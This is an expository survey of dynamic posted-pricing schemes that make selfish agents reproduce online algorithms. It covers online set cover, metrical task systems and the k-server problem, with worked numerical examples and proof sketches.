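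Many good online algorithms cannot be reproduced with prices. In monotonisation, the designer identifies the property that lets prices reproduce an algorithm for the problem at hand, then looks for a new algorithm with that property and a good competitive ratio. The property is usually some form of monotonicity. For example, when drivers park on a tree-shaped road network, moving a driver's destination closer to a space must not make her less likely to get it. Monotonisation has produced prices for moving servers along a line or a tree, and for keeping the longest wait of any job short when machines have different speeds.

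The boundary between the two methods is blurry. Bender and colleagues classify the prices for machines of different speeds as mimicry of an algorithm called Slow-Fit. But Feldman and colleagues could not copy Slow-Fit exactly, so they designed a variant, Flex-Fit, that prices could reproduce. Bender and colleagues also mention a third approach, designing prices from scratch, and give systems that switch between states as an example.

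### Why good algorithms can be hard to price

Some algorithms make several moves in response to one request. Double Coverage, which moves servers along a line, sends the nearest server on each side of a request towards it until one arrives. The agent needs only one server, so the second movement is not among the options she can buy. Cohen and colleagues use a lazy version that moves one server per request and keeps track of where Double Coverage would have put the others. Agents can choose these single moves, but the designer has to check monotonicity again, because the lazy algorithm bases its decisions on the simulated positions, while agents care how far away the real servers are.

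A similar mismatch arises with several randomised parking algorithms that replace the real distances with those in a hierarchically separated tree. The tree groups nearby places into clusters and discards much of the detail, but drivers still walk the real distances. Bender and colleagues see no hope of mimicking these algorithms with prices on a tree-shaped road network.

Another obstacle is a technique called guess-and-double. The algorithm guesses the optimal cost and raises the guess when a request shows that it was too low. It then handles that request under the new guess, but a price setter has to post prices before knowing whether the next request will trigger the change. The combined rule may be impossible to price even if the old and new rules are each easy to price. Suppose there are two free spaces, at 0 and 10, and the old rule sends drivers heading for points beyond 5 to the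 space at 10. If destinations between 6 and 7 trigger a new rule that sends everyone to the space at 0, a driver heading for 5.5 goes right and one heading for 6.5 goes left. Prices can't produce this because they can only set a single threshold beyond which drivers go right. Arndt and colleagues avoid the problem for parking on a line by treating a triggering request as if it had arrived at a nearby point that triggers nothing. This may serve the request badly, but such requests are rare enough for that to be acceptable.

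The cycle test also assumes that the designer knows which rule to reproduce. If an algorithm's next decision depends on where earlier drivers were going, a price setter who sees only the occupied spaces cannot work out the rule, even if it is monotone. In the problem of switching between states, Cohen and colleagues replace the unseen tasks with imaginary ones that are consistent with what earlier agents chose and never more costly than the real ones. This works because their bound still holds after the replacement.

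### Set cover, a problem without distances

Most of the problems that researchers have priced involve distances or processing times. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms for Online Set Cover*, Bender, Desai and colleagues (2024) tried the same methods on online set cover, which involves neither. There are n elements and m sets, and each set S has a cost c(S). Elements arrive one at a time. If an earlier purchase covers the new element, nothing happens. Otherwise, someone must buy a set that contains it, and the purchase is final. For example, the elements could be villages that need mobile coverage, and the sets could be possible masts, each of which reaches certain villages. In the priced version, an uncovered village chooses the mast with the lowest total of building cost and surcharge. The designer wants to keep the total building cost low.

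Without surcharges, the total cost can be far above the optimum. Suppose each of 100 villages can build its own mast for 1, and a regional mast that reaches all of them costs 1.1. Every village builds its own, for a total of 100 instead of 1.1. The ratio between these totals grows without limit as villages are added, even though each village has only two masts to choose from.

Bender, Desai and colleagues characterise the algorithms that prices can reproduce using a preference graph. At a given moment, the graph has an arrow from S to T if the algorithm would buy T for some element that is in both sets. Prices can reproduce the algorithm if and only if this graph never contains a cycle. The combined price has to fall along each arrow, which is impossible around a cycle. If there are no cycles, let l(S) be the number of steps in the longest path that starts at S, and let C be the highest cost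 of any set. A surcharge of l(S) + C − c(S) cancels the building cost c(S) and gives a combined price of l(S) + C, which falls along every arrow. Each element then buys the set containing it that has the lowest combined price, which is the set the algorithm would buy.

The cycle test shows that ties are the only difficulty in set cover. A set costs the same for every element it contains, so if elements exchange sets in a cycle, either the total cost stays the same or some element receives a set that does not cover her. Every set cover algorithm therefore passes Rochet's test, but some fail the strict version. Suppose an algorithm picks B for an element in A and B, C for an element in B and C, and A for an element in C and A. Equal combined prices leave all three elements indifferent, but no prices make all three choices strictly best. A truthful mechanism could still run any online set cover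 algorithm by equalising the combined prices and using the reports to break ties.

For their pricing scheme, Bender, Desai and colleagues use a known algorithm that tracks contributions towards the cost of each set. When an uncovered element arrives, its contribution rises continuously and counts towards every set that contains it, until the contributions to one of these sets equal that set's cost. The algorithm then buys that set, breaking ties in a fixed order. Of the sets that contain the element, it therefore buys the one that had the smallest gap between cost and contributions before the element arrived. These gaps do not depend on which element arrives, so they rank the sets and the preference graph has no cycles.

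In the example with 100 villages, the first village builds its own mast and contributes 1. This also counts towards the regional mast, which now needs only another 0.1, so the second village builds the regional mast. The total cost is 2.1, compared with an optimum of 1.1. In general, the ratio is at most f, the largest number of sets that contain any one element. The contributions to a set never exceed its cost, so all contributions add up to at most the optimal cost. Each contribution counts towards at most f sets, and contributions fully fund every set the algorithm buys.

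No deterministic algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than f. Suppose there are k masts of equal cost and, for every group of masts, a village that exactly those masts reach. The adversary first requests coverage for the village that all k masts reach. After each purchase, it requests coverage for the village that exactly the unbuilt masts reach. After k requests the algorithm has built every mast, although the last one alone would have covered all the requested villages. Prices therefore do as well as the best deterministic algorithm when the ratio is measured by f.

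The known prices can do much worse than online algorithms whose ratios depend on other parameters. A deterministic algorithm by Alon and colleagues has a ratio of order log n · log m. With 1,000 elements and a million sets, that product is about 200 using base-2 logarithms, while f is 500,000 if some element belongs to half the sets. Prices cannot reproduce this algorithm because its preference graph can contain cycles. The algorithm uses guess-and-double, but Bender, Desai and colleagues point out that it would not be monotone even if it knew the optimal cost in advance. They leave open whether prices could reproduce some other algorithm with a similar ratio.

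Their own scheme also needs more information than a price setter might have. After each purchase, it must credit the new contribution to every set that contains the element, including sets that nobody bought. From the sale of a mast, the price setter can tell how large the contribution was but not which village made it. The price setter therefore has to learn each buyer's identity, which in this problem is her entire type. Bender, Desai and colleagues know of no proof, for any problem, that hiding buyers' identities makes good pricing harder.

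## Pricing the states of a metrical task system

Suppose a print shop has a single press that can be set up in m ways. Customers arrive one at a time, and each job runs faster on some set-ups than on others. Changing the set-up takes time, which depends on the old set-up and the new one. A customer can use the press as she finds it or change it first, and the next customer starts from the set-up she leaves.

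Borodin, Linial and Saks (1992), in *An Optimal On-Line Algorithm for Metrical Task System*, introduced a general model of such problems. A metrical task system has m states and a distance d(s, t), the cost of switching from state s to state t. Switching costs the same in both directions, and going through a third state never makes it cheaper. A task is a list of m costs, where w(s) is the cost of processing the task in state s. If the system starts in state s₀ and processes task i in state sᵢ, the total cost is the sum over all tasks of

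d(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) + wᵢ(sᵢ).

In the priced version by Cohen and colleagues, each task belongs to an agent who pays the switching and processing costs, plus a posted price P(s) for the state s she chooses. She therefore picks the state that minimises w(s) + d(current state, s) + P(s). The designer wants to keep the total cost of switching and processing low.

### Why agents need prices to switch

Suppose two states are at distance 4, every task costs 3 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and the system starts in state 1. Without prices, the first agent stays, because staying costs her 3 and switching costs 4. She would bear the whole cost of switching, although it would also benefit all later agents. Every later agent faces the same choice and also stays. After n tasks the total cost is 3n, while switching at the start would have cost 4 in total. The ratio 3n/4 grows without limit as n grows, so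 the price of anarchy is unbounded.

As with parking, asking agents about their tasks would encourage them to lie. Cohen and colleagues observe that an agent could report an infinite cost for every state except the one she prefers.

### What a central algorithm can achieve

Borodin and colleagues proved that the best deterministic online algorithm has a competitive ratio of exactly 2m − 1, whatever the distances are. Their lower bound uses an adversary called the cruel taskmaster, which always puts a tiny cost ε on the algorithm's current state and no cost on the others. The proof compares the algorithm with 2m − 1 offline schedules, of which one is in the algorithm's current state and two are in each other state. While the algorithm stays where it is, it and only one of the schedules incur ε. When the algorithm switches from s to t, one of the two schedules in t switches to s at the same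 cost, which restores the pattern. Apart from a start-up cost and an error that vanishes as ε shrinks, the schedules' total cost is at most the algorithm's cost, so the best schedule has at most 1/(2m − 1) of that cost.

The pricing scheme builds on a simpler algorithm from the same paper, the traversal algorithm. This algorithm visits the states along a fixed route and leaves each one when the processing cost incurred there since arrival equals the distance to the next state. With two states at distance d, a round trip costs 2d in switching and 2d in processing. During that time, any other schedule either switches, which costs at least d, or stays in one state and incurs at least the processing cost of d that the algorithm incurred there. The competitive ratio is therefore at most 4.

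For m states, Borodin and colleagues connect the states with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of m − 1 links that joins them all, and round the length of each link up to a power of two. Their route crosses short links more often than long ones. If L is the longest rounded length, each tour crosses a link of length L/4 four times in each direction, so each link adds at most 2L to the switching cost. The processing cost equals the switching cost, so the total is at most 4(m − 1)L per tour. Any other schedule incurs a cost of at least L/2 in the same period, so the ratio is at most 8(m − 1).

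The traversal is fractional, meaning it can process part of a task in one state and the rest in others. Cohen and colleagues give an example with three states, where state 1 is at distance 2 from state 2 and distance 3 from state 3. The algorithm repeats the route 1, 2, 1, 3. The first task costs 3, 6 and 3 in the three states. The algorithm processes two thirds of it in state 1 at a cost of 2, which equals the distance to state 2, and then moves there. It processes the remaining third in state 2, also at a cost of 2. This equals the distance back to state 1, so the algorithm moves again.

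An agent can't split her task in this way. A central algorithm could avoid splitting by processing the whole task in one of the states that the traversal visits during the task, choosing the one with the lowest processing cost. Borodin and colleagues show that this never increases the total cost. But the states visited depend on the task, and a price setter has to post prices before the task arrives.

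### Following the traversal

Cohen and colleagues solve this by running the fractional traversal as a simulation and letting the real system follow it loosely. Let a be the real system's position on the route and b the simulated traversal's position. When a task arrives, their "follow the traversal" algorithm treats every state between positions a and b as equally easy to reach. To choose a state beyond both positions, it adds the length of the route from the further of the two to that state. It therefore picks the state that minimises

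w(s) + e(s),

where e(s) is 0 for states between a and b, and otherwise the extra length of route to the first place where s occurs. The chosen place becomes the new a. The simulated traversal then processes the same task, which may move b forward.

This algorithm costs at most twice as much as the traversal. The proof keeps track of the gap between a and b, measured along the route, and shows that for every task

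real cost + increase in the gap ≤ 2 × the traversal's cost.

The gap starts at zero and is never negative, so summing these inequalities gives the result. The gap grows when the traversal moves away, and this growth offsets the system's movement when it catches up.

Let F be the traversal's cost for the current task, including the distance T that it travels, so T ≤ F. The chosen state also satisfies w(s) + e(s) ≤ F, because the algorithm minimizes this sum and at least one state that the traversal visits during the task satisfies the bound. Each visited state has e(s) ≤ T. The traversal's processing cost, F − T, is a weighted average of w(s) over the visited states, so at least one of them has w(s) ≤ F − T.

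The proof has nine cases, depending on the order of the old and new positions. In one of them, the real system is behind the traversal and moves forward a distance x along the route without passing the traversal's old position. The switch costs at most x, which is offset because the gap narrows by x. The processing cost w(s) and the distance T that the traversal's own movement adds to the gap are each at most F, so the sum is at most 2F.

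In another case, the real system is ahead and jumps forward by another x, while the traversal stays behind the system's old position. The switch costs at most x and the gap grows by at most x, so the left-hand side is at most w(s) + 2x. Here e(s) = x, so w(s) + x ≤ F and the left-hand side is again at most 2F. The other cases combine the same inequalities.

### The prices

The numbers e(s) depend only on a and b, which are fixed before the task arrives, so the price setter can use them. Cohen and colleagues set

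P(s) = e(s) − d(current state, s).

The price of state s is e(s) minus the switching cost, so the agent's total for s is w(s) + e(s), which is the quantity the algorithm minimises. Some of these prices are negative, but adding a large enough constant to all of them makes them nonnegative. If several states tie for the minimum, the bound holds whichever one the agent picks.

The price setter still has to update the simulated traversal after each agent, which normally requires knowing the task's cost in every state the traversal visits. But the price setter observes only the state each agent chose and her processing cost there. For example, if a customer uses the press as she finds it, the price setter never learns how long her job would have taken on another set-up.

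Cohen and colleagues fill the gap with an imaginary task. If an agent finds the system in state r, chooses state s and pays w(s) to process her task there, they assign every state j the imaginary cost

w̃(j) = max{0, w(s) + d(r, s) + P(s) − d(r, j) − P(j)}.

With the prices above, the imaginary cost in state j simplifies to max{0, w(s) + e(s) − e(j)}. This is the lowest non-negative cost consistent with her choice, because she would have chosen j if its true cost had been any lower. The imaginary cost is therefore never higher than the true one, and the two are equal in the state she chose. An agent with the imaginary task could have made the same choice.

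The simulated traversal processes the imaginary tasks in place of the real ones. This is safe because the traversal is monotone, meaning that lowering the costs of tasks never raises its total cost. With lower task costs, the traversal takes longer to use up its allowance in each state, so it is never further along its route than it would have been with the real tasks. The agents incur the same cost on the real tasks as they would on the imaginary ones, because the costs agree in every state they chose. Their cost is at most twice the traversal's cost on the imaginary tasks, and therefore at most twice its cost on the real tasks.

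The bound also follows without monotonicity. The traversal's guarantee holds for every task sequence, including the imaginary one, and the offline optimum for the imaginary tasks is at most the optimum for the real tasks, because every schedule costs at least as much on the real tasks.

### The two-state example with prices

In the earlier example, the two states are 4 apart, and every task costs 3 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The route alternates between them. Each total in the table includes processing, switching and the price.

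| Agent | Prices of states 1 and 2 | Her totals for states 1 and 2 | Choice | Cost without the price | Imaginary task | Traversal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 4 | state 1 | 3 | (3, 0) | state 1, with 3 of its allowance of 4 used |
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 4 | state 1 | 3 | (3, 0) | state 2 |
| 3 | 0 and −4 | 3 and 0 | state 2 | 4 | (0, 0) | state 2 |
| 4 and later | 0 and 0 | 7 and 0 | state 2 | 0 | (0, 0) | state 2 |

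While processing the second task, the simulated traversal reaches its limit of 4 in state 1 and moves to state 2. State 2 now lies between the real system's position and the traversal's, so its price falls by 4. This covers the full cost of switching, and the third agent switches. The designer could get the same result by charging 4 for state 1 instead of subsidizing state 2. The total cost is 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, compared with an optimum of 4, and it stays at 10 however many agents follow.

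The third agent's imaginary task costs nothing in either state, although her true cost in state 1 was 3. Because the price makes switching free for her, her choice of state 2 shows only that processing her task in state 1 would have cost at least as much. The scheme therefore sometimes underestimates a state's cost, and the traversal may stay in a costly state longer than it would if it were based on the true tasks.

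### How close the bound is to the best possible

The traversal has a ratio of 8(m − 1), and the agents' total cost is at most twice the traversal's, so the price of anarchy is at most 16(m − 1). This bound holds up to an additive constant, which covers the traversal's last unfinished tour. The best possible deterministic ratio is 2m − 1, so the bound is less than eight times as large. For 1,000 states, the bound is 15,984 and the best deterministic ratio is 1,999.

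Much of this gap comes from the choice of traversal. The potential argument needs only a route fixed in advance and a fixed limit on the processing cost at each stop, so the limit need not equal the distance to the next state. The optimal algorithm of Borodin and colleagues has this form because it computes its route and limits from the distances alone. With two states at distance d, for example, it leaves the first state after incurring a processing cost of d and every later one after incurring 2d. The argument about imaginary tasks also carries over, since the optimum for those tasks is no higher than the true optimum. If prices follow this algorithm, the same proof gives a bound of 2(2m − 1), or 3,998 for 1,000 states. Cohen and colleagues state only the bound of 16(m − 1), which already has the right order of growth.

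Both bounds allow any tasks, which is pessimistic for many applications. In the list problem of Sleator and Tarjan, each ordering of the list is a state, so a list of ten items has more than 3.6 million states, yet move-to-front has a ratio of 2. Borodin and colleagues explain that the general lower bound does not apply to such problems because only special tasks can occur. *Improved Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Parametrized Metrical Service Systems* (Gan, Sun and Umboh, 2026) studies systems in which every task rules out some states and has zero cost in the others. If only two different tasks can occur and the algorithm knows them in advance, it can achieve a ratio of 6 for any number of states. With three tasks, the ratio must grow at least logarithmically with the number of states on some sets of distances, even for randomised algorithms. The traversal prices do not use information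 about which tasks can occur, because their route depends only on the distances.

Another way to avoid the worst case is to assume that tasks arise at random. *Markov Metrical Task Systems* (Coester and Tudose, 2026) considers tasks drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and tasks generated by a randomly changing environment whose current condition the algorithm can observe. In both settings, the paper shows how to efficiently find an algorithm whose expected cost per task is arbitrarily close to that of the best online algorithm. The algorithm receives each task before it moves, so a price setter could not use it without further work.

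### Randomised algorithms do far better

When all distances are 1, Borodin and colleagues give a randomised algorithm that works in phases. A state becomes saturated once staying there for the whole phase so far would have cost 1 in processing. The algorithm stays in its state until that state is saturated, then jumps to a random unsaturated one. If k unsaturated states remain, the algorithm is equally likely to be in any of them, so the next saturation forces it to move with probability 1/k. With m states, the expected number of moves per phase is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. Each move and the processing before it cost at most 2 in total, while any offline schedule has a cost of at least 1 per phase. The algorithm's competitive ratio is therefore at most twice the sum, and no randomised algorithm can have a ratio below the sum. For 1,000 states, the best randomised ratio is between about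 7.5 and 15, compared with 1,999 for deterministic algorithms.

Bartal, Blum and colleagues (1997) later gave the first randomised algorithm for arbitrary distances whose ratio grows more slowly than m, in *A polylog(n)-competitive algorithm for metrical task systems*. Its ratio is of order (log m)⁶. Bubeck, Cohen and colleagues (2018) lowered this to order (log m)² in *Metrical task systems on trees via mirror descent and unfair gluing*. Coester and Lee (2019), in *Pure entropic regularization for metrical task systems*, showed that an algorithm can keep this bound for switching costs while its processing cost is at most the optimum's total cost plus a constant.

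Researchers had long conjectured that a ratio of order log m was possible for all distances. Bubeck, Coester and Rabani disproved this in *The Randomized k-Server Conjecture is False!* (2023) by constructing distances for which every randomised algorithm has a ratio of at least order (log m)². They also proved that the ratio is at least of order log m for every set of distances. Gan and colleagues still gave these as the current bounds in July 2026. The best guarantee that holds for all distances is therefore known up to a constant factor, but the ratio for a particular set of distances can lie anywhere between order log m and order (log m)².

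Known posted prices fall far short of this. In their 2024 review of pricing results, Bender, Desai and colleagues list only the bound of order m for task systems. The only problem they know of where prices do worse than online algorithms by more than a constant factor is scheduling on unrelated machines. Better random prices for task systems may therefore exist.

Imaginary tasks are harder to use with random prices, because the tasks depend on the agents' choices, which depend on the prices drawn. The simulated algorithm would then face tasks that depend on its own coin tosses, but its guarantee holds only against an oblivious adversary. A price setter who could see every past task in full would avoid this difficulty, but would still need random prices that lead to suitable choices for every possible next task.

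Bender, Krishnan and colleagues found good random prices for a much narrower problem called metrical search, in which states close permanently one by one and the system must move when its current state closes. When the distances come from a tree, the ratio their prices achieve grows only as a power of the logarithms of the number of states and of the longest distance divided by the shortest.

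## Pricing servers in the k-server problem

In the k-server problem, which Manasse, McGeoch and Sleator introduced in 1988, requests arrive one at a time at points of a metric space. One of k servers must move to each request before the next arrives, and it stays there until it is needed again. The cost is the total distance that the servers travel. For example, the servers could be a repair firm's vans and the requests could be calls from customers. In the priced version by Cohen and colleagues, each customer chooses a server s, bears the cost of its journey and pays its posted price P(s). A customer at r therefore picks the server that minimises d(s, r) + P(s), where d(s, r) is the distance from the server to the customer.

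The k-server problem is a metrical task system whose states are the possible placements of the servers. A request rules out every placement that has no server at the requested point. The traversal prices for task systems would give a very weak guarantee here because there are so many placements. Ten servers on 20 locations have 184,756 possible placements, so the bound of 16(m − 1), where m is the number of placements, is almost three million. On a line or a tree, prices designed for servers lower the bound to 10.

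### Calling the nearest server

Take servers at 0 and 10 on a line, and let requests alternate between 8 and 10, starting with 8. If the servers are free, the first customer calls the right-hand server, which is 2 away, and the next customer calls it back to 10. The right-hand server keeps moving a distance of 2 for each request, while the left-hand server stays at 0. Moving the left-hand server to 8 at the start would have served every request with a total distance of 8. The ratio of the two distances after n requests is 2n/8, so the price of anarchy with free servers is unbounded.

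Deterministic prices cannot achieve a competitive ratio below k when there are more than k locations, because Manasse and colleagues proved that no deterministic online algorithm can. As in paging, the adversary uses k + 1 locations and always requests the empty one. The proof compares the algorithm with k offline schedules, which all keep a server at the latest request but each leave a different one of the other k locations empty. When the next request arrives, only one schedule has no server there, and it moves its server over from the previous request. The algorithm has already covered the same distance in the opposite direction, since its server left the newly requested location to serve the previous request. Apart from start-up moves, the k schedules together therefore move their servers as far as the algorithm does, so the schedule with the least movement covers at most 1/k of that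 distance.

### Two servers: charge half the distance travelled

For two servers there is a price that takes one line to state. An algorithm by Irani and Rubinfeld called Balance2 keeps a record of how far each server has travelled, and serves each request with the server that minimises

distance to the request + ½ · distance travelled so far.

The second term does not depend on the request, so the designer can post it as the price. Irani and Rubinfeld proved that Balance2 has a competitive ratio of 10 in any metric space. Customers may break ties differently from the algorithm, but Cohen and colleagues note that this adds at most a constant to the total cost. The price of anarchy is therefore 10, up to that constant. The best deterministic algorithm for two servers has a ratio of 2, so the guaranteed ratio is five times what central control could achieve.

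In the example, the right-hand server has travelled 0, 4, 8 and 12 before the first four requests at 8, so its price is 0, 2, 4 and 6. The left-hand server has not moved, so its price is still 0. The fourth customer at 8 compares a distance of 8 to the left-hand server with a distance of 2 plus a price of 6 for the right-hand one. She is indifferent, so the left-hand server may now be used.

### Double Coverage on a line

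Cohen and colleagues reach the optimal ratio of k on a line by starting from Double Coverage, an algorithm that Chrobak and colleagues published in 1991. If a request falls between two servers, both move towards it at the same speed until one arrives. If all servers are on one side of it, only the nearest moves. In the example, the first request at 8 moves the right-hand server from 10 to 8 and the left-hand one from 0 to 2. Each further request at 8 brings the left-hand server closer, so the shuttling eventually stops.

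The short proof that Double Coverage has a ratio of k also shows where the additive constant comes from. It tracks the quantity k·M + S, where M is the minimum total distance of pairing the algorithm's servers with those of the offline optimum, and S is the sum of the distances between all pairs of the algorithm's servers.

- When the optimum moves a server by x, M rises by at most x, so the quantity rises by at most kx.
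- When two of the algorithm's servers each move y towards a request between them, M does not rise. The optimum already has a server at the request, and one of the two can be taken as its partner, so its approach makes up for any harm the other does. S falls by 2y, because the two get closer to each other and any third server gains on one what it loses on the other. The fall equals the cost.
- When only the outermost server moves, by y, M falls by y and S rises by (k − 1)y. The quantity falls by ky − (k − 1)y = y, which again equals the cost.

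The quantity never goes below zero. Adding up all the changes gives

cost(Double Coverage) ≤ k · cost(optimum) + S₀,

where S₀ is the sum of the distances between all pairs of servers at the start.

### One server per customer

Each customer calls only one server, so prices can only reproduce a lazy algorithm, which moves a single server directly to the request. Cohen and colleagues therefore simulate Double Coverage with virtual servers. After the virtual servers respond to a request, the lazy algorithm pairs each one with a real server, minimizing the total distance between partners, and sends the real server whose partner is at the request.

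The real servers never travel further in total than the virtual ones. When a virtual server moves by x, the total distance between paired servers rises by at most x. When a real server then travels to its partner, this total falls by the distance it travels. The total starts at zero and cannot become negative, so it cannot fall by more than it has risen. The argument works for any algorithm in any metric space.

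Laziness alone is not enough for prices. Cohen and colleagues use two further properties:

- An algorithm is local if no other server stands on the way between a request and the server that serves it.
- It is monotone if a server that would serve a request at r would also serve a request at any point between itself and r.

On a line, one lowest-cost pairing matches the servers in order, the leftmost virtual server with the leftmost real one and so on. If this pairing would send a real server past another one, the algorithm sends the one in between instead, and swapping partners does not raise the total cost. Monotonicity follows because Double Coverage keeps its servers in order. As the request moves to the right, the virtual server that reaches it either stays the same or changes to one further right. Two neighbouring real servers therefore have a single threshold point between them, and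 requests to its left go to the left-hand server while those to its right go to the right-hand one.

### Prices from threshold points

If v is the threshold between neighbouring servers s and s′, a customer exactly at v must be indifferent:

P(s) + d(s, v) = P(s′) + d(s′, v).

A line with k servers has k − 1 such equations. The designer sets one price freely and computes each of the others from a neighbour's price. With servers at 0, 10 and 16 and thresholds at 6 and 12, a price of 0 for the first server gives 2 for the second, since 0 + 6 = 2 + 4, and 0 for the third, since 2 + 2 = 0 + 4. No agent gains by choosing a server beyond the nearest one on either side, because the prices of two servers never differ by more than the distance between them.

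To run the simulation, the price setter only has to watch where the servers go.

The table shows the method applied to the example with servers at 0 and 10. Between consecutive requests at 8, a request at 10 brings the right-hand server back to 10.

| Request at 8 | Virtual servers beforehand | Threshold | Surcharge on the right-hand server | Customer's totals, left and right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
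| first | 0 and 10 | 5 | 0 | 8 and 2 | right |
| second | 2 and 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 and 4 | right |
| third | 4 and 10 | 7 | 4 | 8 and 6 | right |
| fourth | 6 and 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 and 8 | either |

The surcharges before requests at 8 happen to be the same as under Balance2. At the fourth such request, both virtual servers reach 8 at the same time, and the customer may call either real server. If she calls the left-hand one, the total cost so far is 12 + 8 = 20, and from then on there is a server at each of the two points.

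If she calls the right-hand server, the real servers are at 0 and 8, and both virtual ones are at 8. The threshold is now at the right-hand server's position, 8, and the surcharge on that server is 8. Every customer at or beyond 8 is therefore indifferent between the two servers. The next one, at 10, compares 10 for the left-hand server with 2 + 8 for the right-hand one. Cohen and colleagues remove such ties by moving the threshold slightly away from the server, which makes the surcharge slightly less than 8. If the designer makes these shifts ever smaller, their total effect on the cost can be arbitrarily small. After the shift, the customer at 10 calls the right-hand server back, and the next customer at 8 pays 8 for the left-hand server instead of 2 + 8 for the right-hand one. The total cost is 24.

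### What the additive constant does

The optimum in this example is 8, so totals of 20 and 24 are 2.5 and 3 times the optimum, although k is only 2. Both totals are within the bound for Double Coverage, which is 2 · 8 + 10 = 26 because the servers start 10 apart. Cohen and colleagues' result for the line, a price of anarchy of k, therefore holds only with an additive constant, which their formal definition leaves out.

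Repeating the requests at 8 and 10 for another thousand rounds does not increase the distance the servers travel. To increase it, an adversary has to request new points. Over a long sequence, the optimal solution must then move its servers too, so the constant of 10 becomes negligible.

### Trees, and which algorithms have prices there

On a road network shaped like a tree, Double Coverage moves every server with a clear path to the request, and a server stops once another blocks its way. Chrobak and Larmore proved that its ratio is still k. In *Dynamic Pricing of Servers on Trees*, Cohen, Eden and colleagues (2019) found prices that also have a ratio of k. They also proved that prices with a ratio of α exist on a tree if and only if some lazy and monotone online algorithm has a ratio of α.

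One direction works as it does on the line. In a monotone algorithm, each server serves a connected region around itself. The regions border one another in a tree pattern, so one can again start from any server and compute the prices region by region. A server with no region gets an infinite price.

The other direction follows from the triangle inequality alone. Suppose a customer at r prefers server s. If she were a distance x closer to s along the path, her total for s would fall by exactly x and her total for any other server would fall by at most x, so she would still prefer s. Selfish customers facing prices therefore behave like a monotone algorithm, provided they break ties in a fixed order. This algorithm is also lazy, because each customer calls only one server.

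The characterisation depends on there being no loops. On a ring, as in the earlier parking example, the price equations may be inconsistent even when every region is connected.

The difficult part was finding a suitable algorithm. On a tree, several real servers with a clear path to the request may be candidates to partner the virtual server that reaches it, and picking one arbitrarily can break monotonicity. The 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues gives an example in which either of two servers could serve a request at r, but a request at a point p on the first server's way to r has to go to the second, so choosing the first server for r breaks monotonicity. Their algorithm therefore ranks the candidates. If a virtual server passes through the junction where two candidates' routes meet, coming from one candidate's side, the other candidate has priority. The algorithm then goes through the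 servers in turn and gives each the connected region around it that the ranking allows. Most of the paper is a proof that every point of the tree gets a server. Computing the regions takes polynomial time, because only the junctions, the servers' positions and the points where two virtual servers would arrive together matter.

### The k-server conjecture and the work function algorithm

Manasse and colleagues conjectured in 1988 that a ratio of k is achievable in every metric space. For three decades the best general bound was 2k − 1, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou had proved for the work function algorithm. In *The k-server conjecture is true* (September 2026), Coester, Koutsoupias and Zbysiński proved that this algorithm has a ratio of k in every metric space. The additive constant is again the sum of the initial distances between all pairs of servers.

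The work function w(X) is the lowest offline cost of serving all requests so far and finishing with the servers in placement X. One can compute it without knowing the future. When a request arrives at r and the servers are in placement C, the algorithm moves the server s that minimises

d(s, r) + w(C with s replaced by r).

It thus weighs the length of the journey against how good the resulting placement looks in hindsight.

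The proof bounds the largest rise in w over all placements at each request. An older argument by Chrobak and Larmore shows that the algorithm's cost plus the final value of w is at most the sum of these rises, so it suffices to bound the sum by (k + 1) times the optimum plus a constant. Coester and colleagues represent a cost c by the formal power zᶜ. Multiplying two powers adds their costs, and the lowest exponent in a sum is the smallest cost. Each location gets a column of k such expressions, and w(X) is the lowest exponent in the determinant of the columns for X. A second, larger matrix, built from products of pairs of columns, gives a quantity that rises at every request by at least as much as w does at any placement. Coester and colleagues had proved the three-server case themselves, and the model ChatGPT 6 Astra then derived an argument for every k.

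This result does not immediately provide prices, because the term added to the distance depends on both the server and r, and the price setter does not know r when posting prices. In Balance2, the added term depends only on the server, so it can serve as the price.

On a line, prices can reproduce the algorithm despite the dependence. When a request between two neighbouring servers moves to the right by x, its distance from the left server grows by x and its distance from the right server shrinks by x, while neither work function value changes by more than x. The comparison can therefore only shift towards the right server, so a single threshold separates the requests served by each. This pricing offers no improvement over Double Coverage.

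In other metric spaces it can be impossible. Take four locations A, B, P and Q with these distances:

| | B | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| B | | 4 | 5 |
| P | | | 4 |

Two servers start at A and B. The first request is at Q and the second is at A. The work function algorithm moves the server at A to Q and then back. The next request could be at P or Q.

| Next request | Server from | Distance | Work function of the new placement | Sum |
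|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 3 | 9 | **12** |
| P | B | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Q | A | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Q | B | 5 | 5 | **10** |

The work function algorithm serves P from A and Q from B. The work function is low in the last row because the server from B could have moved to Q at the start, a distance of 5, and stayed there. A customer at P will call the server at A only if the price at A is at most 1 more than the price at B. A customer at Q will call the server at B only if the price at A is at least 2 more than the price at B. No prices meet both conditions, so posted prices cannot reproduce the work function algorithm in every metric space.

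Prices therefore cannot reproduce this algorithm, but they may be able to reproduce another one with a similar ratio, as they can on trees. No such algorithm seems to have been published. For three or more servers in a general metric space, no known prices seem to have a guarantee that depends only on k.

### Harmonic, a random rule without memory

The Harmonic algorithm might seem easier to price because it does not depend on past requests, so a price setter would need to see only the servers' current positions. If a server is already at the request, no server moves. Otherwise, the algorithm picks a server at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the servers' distances from the request, so a server at distance 1 is twice as likely to move as one at distance 2.

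For decades the best known upper bound on Harmonic's competitive ratio grew like 2ᵏ log k. In November 2026, Huang's *The HARMONIC Online k-Server Algorithm Is poly(k)-Competitive* lowered it to 2k⁴ in every metric space. The new bound holds even against an adversary who chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier random choices. The ratio is at least k(k + 1)/2, so for ten servers it lies between 55 and 20,000.

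When all distances are equal, as in paging, prices can easily reproduce Harmonic. The designer draws a tiny random price for each server before every request. A customer with a server at her own location uses it, and any other customer chooses the server with the lowest price. Each server is equally likely to have the lowest price.

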